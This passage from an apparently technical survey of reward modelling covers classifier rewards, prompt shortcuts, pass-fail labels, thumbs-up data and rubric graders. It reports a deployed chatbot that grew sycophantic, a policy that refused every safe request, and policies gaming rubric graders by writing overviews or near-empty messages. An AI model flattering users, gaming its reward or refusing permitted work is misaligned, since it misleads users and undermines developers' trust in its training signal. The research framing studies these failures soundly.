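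One version of the policy was trained directly on the classifier's logit. For the other versions, the classifier simulated an annotator by always picking the most positive continuation, and a reward model was trained on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy did nearly as well as with direct access to the classifier. This result is encouraging for learning from comparisons, but it also means that when an attribute already has a good classifier, using it directly is simpler than collecting comparisons.

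A classifier that scores a whole completion gives every token the same credit. Take the sentence "The service was slow, but the food was wonderful." If a sentiment classifier scores it as positive, the policy learns to write "slow" as well as "wonderful". Li and colleagues avoid this by applying Bayes' rule to one token at a time:

$$P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, a) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i})\, \frac{P(a \mid y_{\leq i})}{P(a \mid y_{<i})}.$$

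Here $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, including the prompt, and $y_{\leq i}$ also includes the token. The fraction is the factor by which the token changes the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. When the fractions for all tokens are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving $P(a \mid x,y)/P(a \mid x)$, the result for the whole completion.

Li and colleagues use a simpler reward, the logistic function of the difference between the two probabilities. If "slow" lowers the probability of a positive sentence from 0.5 to 0.2 and "wonderful" raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, the two tokens get rewards of 0.43 and 0.65. The exact conditioning result no longer applies, because a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the fraction but barely changes the difference.

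They tested the method on a version of GPT-2 and judged the output with a different classifier. On prompts that usually lead to negative text, the trained policy wrote positive continuations 69% of the time, compared with 43% for PPO and 47% for Quark, a reinforcement learning method that also scores whole texts. On neutral prompts, all three exceeded 94%. For toxicity, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 10.5%, but PPO reduced it to 13% and Quark to 11.8%, so most of the improvement came from having a classifier reward at all. Scoring single tokens made the most difference on the prompts that usually lead to negative text.

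The same paper found that when the classifier's scores were used unchanged as rewards, both the diversity of the text and the share with the requested sentiment fell as training continued. The researchers got better results by sorting the rewards into bands and adding random noise within each band, so that the policy could learn which tokens helped but not the classifier's exact scoring pattern.

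They also combined several classifiers, for sentiment, topic and tense. A small network set each classifier's weight for each token, since a word such as "was" is more informative about tense than about food. Replacing this network with a plain average lowered the share of texts in the right tense from 89.5% to 70.8%.

Unfinished text is also hard to judge because most classifiers learn from finished text. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier worked about as well as one trained on partial sentences. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, instead start from preference pairs and label every prefix of the chosen completion 1 and every prefix of the rejected one 0. They weight the cross-entropy so that neighbouring prefixes get similar scores when the next token was likely, and add it to the Bradley-Terry loss. This raised a 2-billion-parameter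 reward model's average RewardBench score from 73.0% to 75.8%.

### When the prompt gives away the label

Suppose a developer who wants to reward accuracy labels answers to questions, half about capital cities and half about obscure court cases. The answers about capital cities are correct 90% of the time, and those about court cases 10% of the time.

A classifier can predict these labels very well without reading the answers. If it gives every answer about capitals a probability of 0.9 and every answer about court cases 0.1, it predicts 90% of the labels correctly. It is perfectly calibrated, and its average loss is 0.33, less than half the 0.69 of a classifier that always outputs 0.5. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one from the whole dataset, it scores the correct one higher 81% of the time, scores them equally 18% of the time and scores the incorrect one higher 1%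 of the time.

A classifier whose score depends only on the prompt cannot rank two answers to the same question, because it gives both the same score. If it were used as the reward, best-of-n sampling would choose at random, and the best policy under the KL penalty would be the reference policy.

A developer can detect this problem by testing the classifier on same-prompt pairs. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the classifier does no better than a coin flip. A reward model trained on same-prompt comparisons couldn't have learned this shortcut, because scores that depend only on the prompt give a loss of 0.69 on every pair, however easy the question is.

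Developers don't always run this check on classifiers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tests whether preference-based reward models rank the preferred completion higher, but for classification-style ones it tests whether each score is close to its label of 0 or 1. In the example above, a classifier that ignored the answers would get 90% on the second test.

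Real classifiers read both the prompt and the completion. They may learn to rely on the prompt first, because it predicts most of the labels here and recognising a question's topic is much easier than checking a citation. With enough data, they should also learn from the completion, because only the completion can reduce the loss that remains.

A related failure occurs in controlled text generation, where the prompt alone can partly reveal the attribute label. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) worked with a model that reads a news article and an instruction to write either a long or a short headline. They trained a classifier to guess from the article alone whether its real headline was long or short. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common length. Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, and some topics and news outlets tended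 to have headlines of one length.

The headline-writing model had learned the same associations. It followed the length instruction 89.6% of the time when the instruction matched the length of the article's real headline, but only 64.1% of the time when the instruction asked for the other length.

### Balancing the labels

The most direct remedy is to label several completions of each prompt and keep equal numbers with and without the attribute. A classifier that uses only the prompt is then right half the time. The number of completions needed depends on how evenly the attribute splits them. If 90% of answers to a prompt are correct, two random answers include one correct and one incorrect only 18% of the time, and a set of eight includes at least one of each 57% of the time. This method excludes prompts whose completions all get the same label.

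Reweighting is cheaper because it uses the labels a developer already has. It weights each example by one divided by the probability of its label given the prompt. In the accuracy example, an incorrect answer about capitals counts 10 times and a correct one about 1.1 times, so the two groups have equal influence. The drawback is that a few examples carry a lot of weight. If annotators mislabel a random 2% of the answers about capitals, about 16% of the answers marked incorrect are actually correct, and these errors also get the tenfold weight.

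Chai and colleagues compared two remedies on three tasks. One resampled the existing data with these weights. The other used a first version of the model to write an output for every attribute value, so that each context came with several contrasting outputs, and removed any output that lacked the attribute it was meant to have. The table gives the percentage of outputs with the requested attribute:

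| Training data | News headlines | Sentences in paper reviews | Search adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Resampled | 79.0 | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| Contrasting outputs for each context | 82.5 | 87.1 | 80.5 |

Resampling removed the link between context and attribute. On the training data for headlines, the accuracy of guessing the length from the article fell from 80% to 52%. But this barely improved control over headlines and adverts, and the result for reviews was worse. Contrasting outputs helped on all three tasks, even though it left more of the link in place than resampling did for headlines and adverts. Chai and colleagues trained text generators, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to reward models. It is still plausible that contrasting outputs would help classifiers more than resampling, since two completions of one prompt with different labels provide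 more direct evidence about what separates the labels than repeated examples do.

A developer can also keep the yes-or-no labels and change the loss. Take two completions of one prompt, with logits $f_1$ and $f_2$, and suppose that exactly one of them has the attribute. If the two labels are independent, the chance that it is the first is

$$\frac{q_1(1-q_2)}{q_1(1-q_2) + q_2(1-q_1)} = \frac{e^{f_1}}{e^{f_1} + e^{f_2}} = \sigma(f_1 - f_2).$$

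This is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits as rewards. Pairing each passing completion with a failing one for the same prompt therefore turns yes-or-no labels into ordinary preference pairs, and any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out. The common zero point also cancels out, but a developer can restore it by adding some of the standard cross-entropy loss.

If the two completions come from different prompts, the formula still holds, but the prompt's effect no longer cancels out. In the accuracy example, the classifier that ignores the answers would score the correct answer higher in 81% of such pairs and tie in most of the rest.

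### A classifier trained on winners and losers

The type of label and the loss can be chosen separately. Sun and colleagues tested a classifier's loss on comparison data. They labeled the winner of each comparison 1 and the loser 0, split up the pairs, and trained a classifier on the individual completions. They used its logit as the reward.

This classifier estimates how likely a completion is to beat a random opponent. It differs from Bradley-Terry in the way a chess player's win percentage differs from an Elo rating, which gives more credit for beating a grandmaster than for beating a beginner.

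In their tests with simulated annotators and best-of-500 sampling, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers then varied the annotators' skill so that between 5% and 38% of the 40,000 labels were wrong. All the reward models got worse as errors increased, but the classifiers declined less. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With annotator skill held fixed, the classifiers also did better than Bradley-Terry at 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 labels.

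A possible explanation is that knowing the opponent helps only if the result is reliable. Losing to an excellent completion shouldn't count for much against a good one, and Bradley-Terry accounts for that. But when a third of the results are wrong, information about the opponent is mostly noise.

Human labels probably have an error rate in the range where the classifiers did better. At the 73% agreement discussed earlier, about 16% of labels would be wrong if all disagreement were error. But much human disagreement reflects differences in taste, which the simulated errors didn't include.

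Another advantage is that a developer can use any standard classifier. Sun and colleagues tested two, including LightGBM, which uses many small decision trees rather than a neural network. They note that the Bradley-Terry model left them with only one practical choice, because it has to score both completions with the same network and subtract one score from the other.

These results are weak evidence about classifiers trained on real yes-or-no judgements. In Sun and colleagues' ordinary condition, each comparison supplied one winner and one loser for the same prompt, so the labels were balanced within every prompt and the classifier couldn't use the shortcut in the accuracy example. When a developer labels single completions as good or bad, nothing guarantees this balance, so a classifier could learn the shortcut.

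### Pass-or-fail labels for video

The largest test of yes-or-no labels here comes from video generation. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, had annotators watch single videos and decide whether each one passed or failed on three attributes:

- Subject deformity covers errors such as distorted limbs or a face that melts between frames.
- Physical plausibility covers motion, gravity and collisions.
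- Semantic alignment is whether the video matches its prompt.

They labelled 250,000 videos for training and 50,000 from other companies' models for testing, with 20,000 prompts in total.

To check the labels, they had five annotators judge some material both ways, as single videos and as pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from how often two annotators give the same item different labels:

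$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

The disagreement expected by chance is how often annotators would disagree if all the labels were shuffled among the items. Alpha was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for comparisons, so annotators disagreed about half as often as chance would predict when they judged single videos and about two-thirds as often when they compared pairs.

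The raw rates, 77% agreement for single videos and 55% for pairs, make the gap look larger than it is. The alpha values imply that chance agreement was about 55% for single videos and only 30% for pairs. With three answer options, chance agreement can't fall below 33%, so the comparison task must have offered at least four. Annotators choosing between "better" and "slightly better" will disagree more often than annotators choosing between "pass" and "fail", even if they see the videos the same way.

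The agreement study was also small, so chance could account for some of the difference it found. Lian and colleagues report a second statistic, Fleiss's kappa, which differs from this form of alpha only by a correction for sample size. The gap between the two statistics implies that the study used about 75 videos and 60 pairs.

Higher agreement doesn't make a label more informative, either, because two videos that both pass get the same label even if everyone would prefer the first. The study does support the claim that people can apply a specific pass-or-fail standard with moderate consistency, much as they could with Sparrow's rules.

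Lian and colleagues trained their main reward model on pairs made from these labels instead of training an ordinary classifier. They treated every passing video as better than every failing one, drew 350,000 pass-fail pairs without regard to the prompt, and used the Bradley-Terry loss. They added 150,000 pairs of passing videos as ties, with a soft label of 0.5.

Pass-fail pairs don't limit how much the scores of passing videos can differ. A reward model might give a few of them very high scores because of some irrelevant feature, and the video generator would learn to produce that feature. Training on ties between passing videos addresses this by pulling their scores together. The researchers left out ties between failing videos because a video with a slightly bent finger and one with a melting face both fail but aren't equally bad.

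They compared these choices by training HunyuanVideo, Tencent's video generator, against several reward models. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of test comparisons that the reward model got right, and the last column is a benchmark score for how realistic the generated people look:

| Training of the reward model | Accuracy | Realism of people |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 |
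| Pass-fail pairs only | 77.6 | 0.869 |
| Pass-fail pairs and all ties | 77.8 | 0.870 |
| Pass-fail pairs and ties between passing videos | 78.3 | 0.900 |

The three reward models are almost equally accurate, but the generators differ more. The ties between passing videos seem to have changed the spacing of the scores in a way that pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

The paper also contains evidence against the plain classifier. A reward model trained only with binary cross-entropy reached 76.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the full method, though Lian and colleagues didn't train a generator against this classifier. Adding cross-entropy to the full method left accuracy at 78.3% but lowered the realism score from 0.900 to 0.883. They attribute the lower realism score to a smaller average gap between the scores of passing and failing videos, which fell from 3.72 to 2.97. That can't be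 the whole explanation, because their policy training divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so shrinking every gap by the same factor would change nothing. The relative spacing of the scores must also have changed.

Pairing across prompts made almost no difference to accuracy. For deformity and plausibility, accuracy on the outside companies' videos was 79.5% with cross-prompt pairs and 79.2% with same-prompt pairs. For semantic alignment, it was 60.3% and 59.3%. Sun and colleagues had found a clear advantage for cross-prompt pairs, but mainly when completions of the same prompt were too similar. A pass-fail pair differs in quality even when both videos share a prompt, so cross-prompt pairing had less to improve. It is still useful in practice because it allows videos into the training data even if their prompt has only one video or all the videos for their prompt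 passed.

A reward model trained on cross-prompt pairs can still learn the prompt shortcut, for example that prompts about gymnasts tend to fail and prompts about mountains tend to pass. But the generator improved, which suggests that this reward model learned more than that, because policy training only used differences between videos of the same prompt.

It is unclear how far this applies to text. An extra finger in an image is plainly a defect, and two people can agree on it without discussing what the user wanted. Whether a text contains an insult is a similar question, but whether it is helpful is not, and answers that pass as helpful may still differ a great deal in how helpful they are. Lian and colleagues propose tying two passing items only if a shared pass means that they are equally good, or nearly so, on that attribute.

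### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot users give developers free yes-or-no labels when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The prompts come from real use, the completions come from the deployed model, and the person judging each completion knows what they wanted. Some methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization, train a policy directly on these labels, but a developer can also fit a classifier to them and use its output as a reward.

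A classifier can learn to predict the label from the prompt instead of the completion. This problem is worst with yes-or-no labels because most prompts get one completion and at most one vote, so the labels can't be balanced within a prompt. For example, the classifier can learn that people who ask for help with tax forms are annoyed and people who ask for birthday poems are pleased. If it also sees the earlier conversation, it can learn which users click thumbs-down on everything. Regenerated completions provide some comparisons within a prompt, but people mostly regenerate answers they already dislike.

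Few users vote, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with an answer, and 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users vote. Then only 44% of the votes are thumbs up. If these voting rates are the same for every answer, the ranking doesn't change, because every logit falls by $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$.

Uneven voting stops being harmless when the answer itself affects who votes. If flattery makes satisfied users 1.5 times as likely to vote, without satisfying anyone new, a flattering answer gains $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ in logit. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for a logit reward would then multiply the reference policy's ratio of flattering to equally good plain answers by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

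Users also vote immediately. They may reward a confident medical answer that they discover a week later was wrong, or an answer that takes their side in an argument. Paid annotators have similar biases, but a developer can tell them to check facts and can discard careless work.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes a failure to which such data may have contributed. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI writes that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day.

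The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made this worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so they share a bias with the reward signal they are supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because the test and trial results were good. It later said it would treat problems of this kind as reasons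 to block a release, even when other measurements are favourable.

OpenAI's account is a judgement about the likely cause rather than the result of a controlled experiment. The company did not publish results for the same update without the thumbs data, or say how much weight that signal had, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from it. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It may be safer for a developer to use thumbs-down clicks to find prompts on which the model does badly, then have annotators judge several completions of each one.

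## Written criteria applied by a language model

An attribute classifier learns to recognize an attribute such as politeness from labelled examples, so every new attribute needs new labels. A large language model can already follow a written description of the attribute, so a developer can write one and have the model annotate completions in place of a person. The model either chooses between two completions under a written principle or grades one completion against a rubric (a list of criteria).

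### Choosing under a principle

To get a comparison, the developer gives the language model a prompt, two completions and a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful". The model's probabilities for answering "A" and "B", rescaled to sum to 1, can serve as a soft label. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.2, the label for A is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The developer then trains a reward model on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, which still doesn't change if the rewards for all completions of a prompt shift by the same amount. To compare the same pairs on another attribute, the developer changes the principle and runs the language model again.

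Bai and colleagues' Constitutional AI (2022) made this method widely known. Lee and colleagues (2023) tried it on tasks such as summarisation and found that policies trained with AI labels were about as good as those trained with human labels.

A principle as short as "less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to follow a detailed policy on which requests to refuse and in what tone. They broke the policy into statements that a language model can check one at a time, such as whether a completion apologises briefly or criticises the user. The model's probability of "yes" for each statement is a feature $\phi_i$, and the total reward is

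$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model that learned only from human comparisons of helpfulness.

To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four completions for each of 6,700 prompts, with a known quality ranking. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. For each pair of differently ranked completions, the loss is $\max(0,\, 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$, which is zero when the better completion scores at least 1 higher. For the rules, the researchers needed human labels on only 518 completions, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

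They compared the result with a policy that learned from human safety labels. Members of the team judged the answers without knowing which policy had written them:

| Training data | No forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

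The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it treats a forbidden answer and a needless refusal as about equally bad. A developer who cares more about forbidden answers might still choose the human labels. The human-labeled comparisons at first included too few low-ranked refusals, a problem that better collection could have avoided. As a result, the policy in the first run refused every safe request in the test set, and the team had to repair the data.

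### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, grade single completions and give each prompt its own criteria. If $c_j$ is 1 when the completion meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes that the completion should avoid. With those weights, a rubric for the prompt about panicking before a talk might look like this:

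| Criterion | Weight | Warm answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a specific step to take tonight | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids brushing the worry aside | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Helps the speaker choose which points to make | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses no more than 20 words | 0.3 | No | Yes |

The language model reads the prompt, one completion and one criterion, and answers yes or no. The warm answer scores 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.6 out of a possible 2.9, for a reward of 0.90. The blunt answer scores 1.3, for a reward of 0.45. Unlike a preference record, the table shows why one answer scored higher.

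Suppose the developer now wants answers to suggest a way of staying calm during the talk. The developer can add a line to the rubric, with a weight of 0.7 for example, without having anyone relabel the data. Neither answer suggests a way of staying calm, so their rewards fall to 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 and 1.3/3.6 = 0.36, and the next round of policy training favours completions that suggest one.

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the completion meets, so it also has a fixed scale. Comparisons across prompts still need care, because an answer that scores 0.9 under a demanding rubric may be better than one that scores 0.9 under an easy rubric.

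The usual reward for mathematics and programming comes from a rubric with one criterion that a program can check, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining such checks with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

Checking criteria one at a time takes a lot of computation. With 20,000 prompts, 16 completions of each and an average of 7.5 criteria, one pass needs 2.4 million judgements. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which needs only 320,000 judgements. The single rating worked better than the weighted sum, though it doesn't show which criteria a completion missed.

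### Rubrics or one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded completions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. In the main baseline, GPT-4o-mini rated each completion from 1 to 10 with no rubric. Using rubrics improved results over this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

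A smaller run, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The table gives scores on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts:

| Reward | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric, and using both worked best. Rubrics written by people scored 34.8%, slightly below rubrics that a language model wrote using a reference answer.

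GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain on HealthBench may come from the policy learning to fit GPT-4o-mini's scoring biases. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain is more trustworthy. None of the baselines used a reward model trained on comparisons.

### Tests against trained reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) started from 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. Four small Qwen models answered each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways such answers could fail and rated the importance of each from 0 to 100.

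Next, the policy wrote two completions of each prompt. The large model scored both on every criterion, and where a program could check the criterion too, its result counted equally. The weighted average decided which completion to mark as chosen. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the widest gap on at least one criterion and trained the policy on them with DPO. For the baselines, they labelled pairs with two public reward models, or with the same 72-billion-parameter model and no checklist:

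| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Language model, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Language model with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first two benchmarks test whether answers satisfy explicit requirements, and the other two test general conversation. Grading with the checklist clearly worked better than using the same grader without one. It also beat both reward models at following requirements, but the Skywork model's labels produced a much better policy on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too broad.

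Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a later experiment with a similar result in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Before training, they prepared a rubric and a set of small checking programs for each prompt. The reward was the average of the rubric score, the share of programs the completion passed and an overall rating of the completion. They trained four policies using 13,000 prompts, and the policies' average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

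For one 7-billion-parameter policy, they kept the prompts and the training budget fixed and changed only the reward:

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric, overall rating and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Nearly all of the new rubric-based reward's advantage over the Skywork reward model comes from IFEval and IFBench, which test explicit instructions such as word limits. On WritingBench, the two perform almost equally. The two also differ in the models they use. Skywork is an existing model with 8 billion parameters, while the new reward uses GPT-5 to write the rubrics and a 35-billion-parameter model to apply them.

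Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair comparison of the two kinds of data in *RLBFF*. They took people's written feedback on some 40,000 pairs of completions and had a language model turn it into yes-or-no judgements on named principles, such as "code readability: no". They kept a principle only if every annotator of that completion had mentioned something similar. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000.

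They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model to read a prompt, a completion and a principle and answer yes or no. The reward is $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$, the same logit that an attribute classifier produces, except that the user can change the attribute by typing a new one. The model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, two collections of answer pairs that mostly test correctness. A baseline Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences for the same prompts and completions scored 78.5 and 68.9.

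In those tests the researchers gave their model the principle that best described each category of question, which a Bradley-Terry model can't use. When they gave it "accuracy of information" for every question instead, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9. It was still ahead, but by only two points on JudgeBench.

Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter policy. Its Arena-Hard v2 score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with rewards from a principle-following grader and to 47.5 with rewards from the Bradley-Terry model. Here the grader was a different model that reasons at length before answering and takes about 100 times as much computation, so the 8-point gap can't be attributed to the principles alone.

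### Giving the grader people's reasons

Written feedback can also go straight into the grader's instructions. *PrivacyAlign* deals with software agents that write messages for a user and may reveal private details. In each of 1,350 scenarios, people compared two possible messages. They marked whether each leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task needed, chose the better one and explained why. The dataset has 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

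The researchers turned these annotations into rewards in two ways. One grader was an untrained language model that read people's labels and reasons for the two original messages before it compared new messages for the same scenario. The other was a reward model that learned from the annotations in advance and then judged new messages without them. The table gives the percentage of messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything important:

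| Policy | Before training | Trained reward model | Grader that reads annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 18.4 | 28.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1 | 26.1 | 32.6 |

The trained reward model reduced leaks, but the policies trained with it omitted more. This is expected, since its training data included the preferences and leak labels but not the omission labels or written reasons. The researchers left out the omission labels because annotators had marked only about one message in six. The experiment therefore shows that richer information helped, but not whether it works better in the instructions or in the weights. Using a language model that reads annotations also requires people to annotate every training prompt, whereas a trained reward model can score unlabelled prompts.

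### Order and length

A language model that compares two completions may favour whichever comes first. Wang and colleagues tested RewardAnything-8B, a grader that applies written principles, on JudgeBench. It picked the better answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders for 62.6% of pairs, so it was right in only one order for 17%.

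*PrivacyAlign* has the grader compare each pair in both orders and averages the scores. This cancels any constant preference the grader has for the first or second position, but doubles the number of comparisons. Grading each completion separately avoids position bias altogether.

Having a language model apply written criteria doesn't remove the bias toward length and formatting, which also affects human annotators. In RM-Bench's easy pairs, the better answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and in its hard pairs, the worse answer is. Weng and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scored 85.7 on easy pairs and 69.5 on hard ones. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen grader, the drop from easy to hard pairs was 10.8 points with an overall rating and 8.5 with their combined reward. For a stronger Qwen grader, the combined reward raised both scores but widened the drop from 4.5 points to 7.5.

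Criteria can help more when the grader has been trained to follow them. Wang and colleagues' model scored 5 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones, while their Bradley-Terry model scored 25 points lower.

### What the criteria leave out

Two answers can meet every criterion and still differ in quality. To measure how much their rubrics missed, Weng and colleagues used them to rank answers in *RewardBench 2*. The rubrics alone scored 77.0, while a single overall rating by the same grader scored 80.0. Combining the two raised the score to 84.7, and adding the checking programs raised it to 85.1. The overall rating evidently reflects qualities that the criteria don't cover.

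How the criteria are written matters too. When Viswanathan and colleagues had the language model write checklists from the instruction alone, without seeing any flawed answers, the trained policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench instead of 75.3. A dangerous request doesn't include the requirement to decline it, and their checklists ranked answers poorly on safety, with 71.4% accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs against 93.0% for the Skywork reward model.

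A criterion can even reward the wrong behaviour. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical data, one pitfall criterion about a treatment that can be dangerous if given too fast begins "Does not mention the risks". Their weighted sum adds 0.9 for each pitfall criterion that a completion satisfies, which assumes the wording describes good behaviour. A grader that read this criterion literally would award the 0.9 to completions that left out the warning. In one of their tests, removing all the pitfall criteria made no difference to the policy's score, and the researchers suspect that language models are bad at guessing which mistakes matter.

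Graders may also neglect a criterion they are given. Wang and colleagues built a test from 487 pairs in which people agreed that only one answer satisfied a given principle. Their reasoning grader picked the right answer 83.8% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the model that answers without reasoning first. When the principle was to avoid repetition, the scores were 82.1% and 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models check for correctness regardless of the principle because they were trained mostly on mathematics and code.

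### Graders that share the policy's errors

If a policy fails to treat a medical detail as private, a grader built from the same language model may make the same mistake. *PrivacyAlign* tests this directly, because its policy and grader started as copies of one model. Without human annotations, these models matched people's three-way verdicts (first message, second message or tie) only 43% to 52% of the time, and using one as the grader made the policy worse. With the annotations in its instructions, the same model was the best grader in the study.

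Repeating the judgement doesn't correct such errors. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores for each criterion, but averaging removes only random variation. Agreement between different graders can also mislead, as it can between annotators. When four leading models read the annotations in *PrivacyAlign*, their agreement with one another about leaks rose to a kappa of 0.71. On a separate set of 60 messages that the researchers had carefully labelled, the same models' agreement with those labels was only 0.54, even when they were given people's annotations of the other message in the pair.

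A larger grader makes fewer mistakes. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the smallest model judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%. But a grader much larger than the policy adds to the cost, and a developer may have no larger model to grade its most capable one.

### Policies that learn to satisfy the grader

Training pushes the model toward the easiest way to raise the reward. Under the example rubric, deleting "Don't worry so much" from the blunt answer would satisfy the second criterion and raise the reward from 0.45 to 0.76 without making the answer any kinder.

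Viswanathan and colleagues saw this happen on a larger scale. Some of their early policies wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every item in a checklist. They added a criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response should address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

In *PrivacyAlign*, agents could have avoided leaks by writing almost nothing. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted up to 4 points from any message with less than half the average length of the two original messages. The comparison scores only range from −2 to +2, so the penalty outweighs anything a nearly empty message could gain. Both repairs depended on someone anticipating or noticing the trick, and a subtler one could go unnoticed because the score would keep rising.

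### Where people still compare answers

Researchers still check graders against human judgements. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made a deliberately worse version of each, and counted how often graders of different sizes scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics raised accuracy at every size, and most for small graders. Wang and colleagues had three volunteers check 126 of their extracted principles, and the majority agreed with 88.9% of them.

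Human judgments also contribute to the reward in Mu and colleagues' system, where the rules correct a reward model trained on human comparisons. When the researchers removed that model's score on safety prompts, the policy refused slightly more safe requests.

These checks mostly use a fixed set of answers, but policy training keeps producing new ones. A developer can periodically sample pairs from the latest policy, ask people to choose the better answer in each, and count how often the rubric gives that answer the higher score. If the rubric score rises while this agreement falls, the policy is probably learning to score well with the grader without producing answers people prefer. The developer can then look for the missing criterion in the pairs where people and the grader disagree.

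## Training directly on feedback without a reward model

The methods so far turn judgements into scores and then train the policy towards higher scores. Reward-free methods train the policy directly on the labelled completions, without a separate scoring network. A person or model still has to judge those completions. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which several of the experiments above used, needs the same preference pairs as a reward model. Other methods need only a yes-or-no label for each completion.

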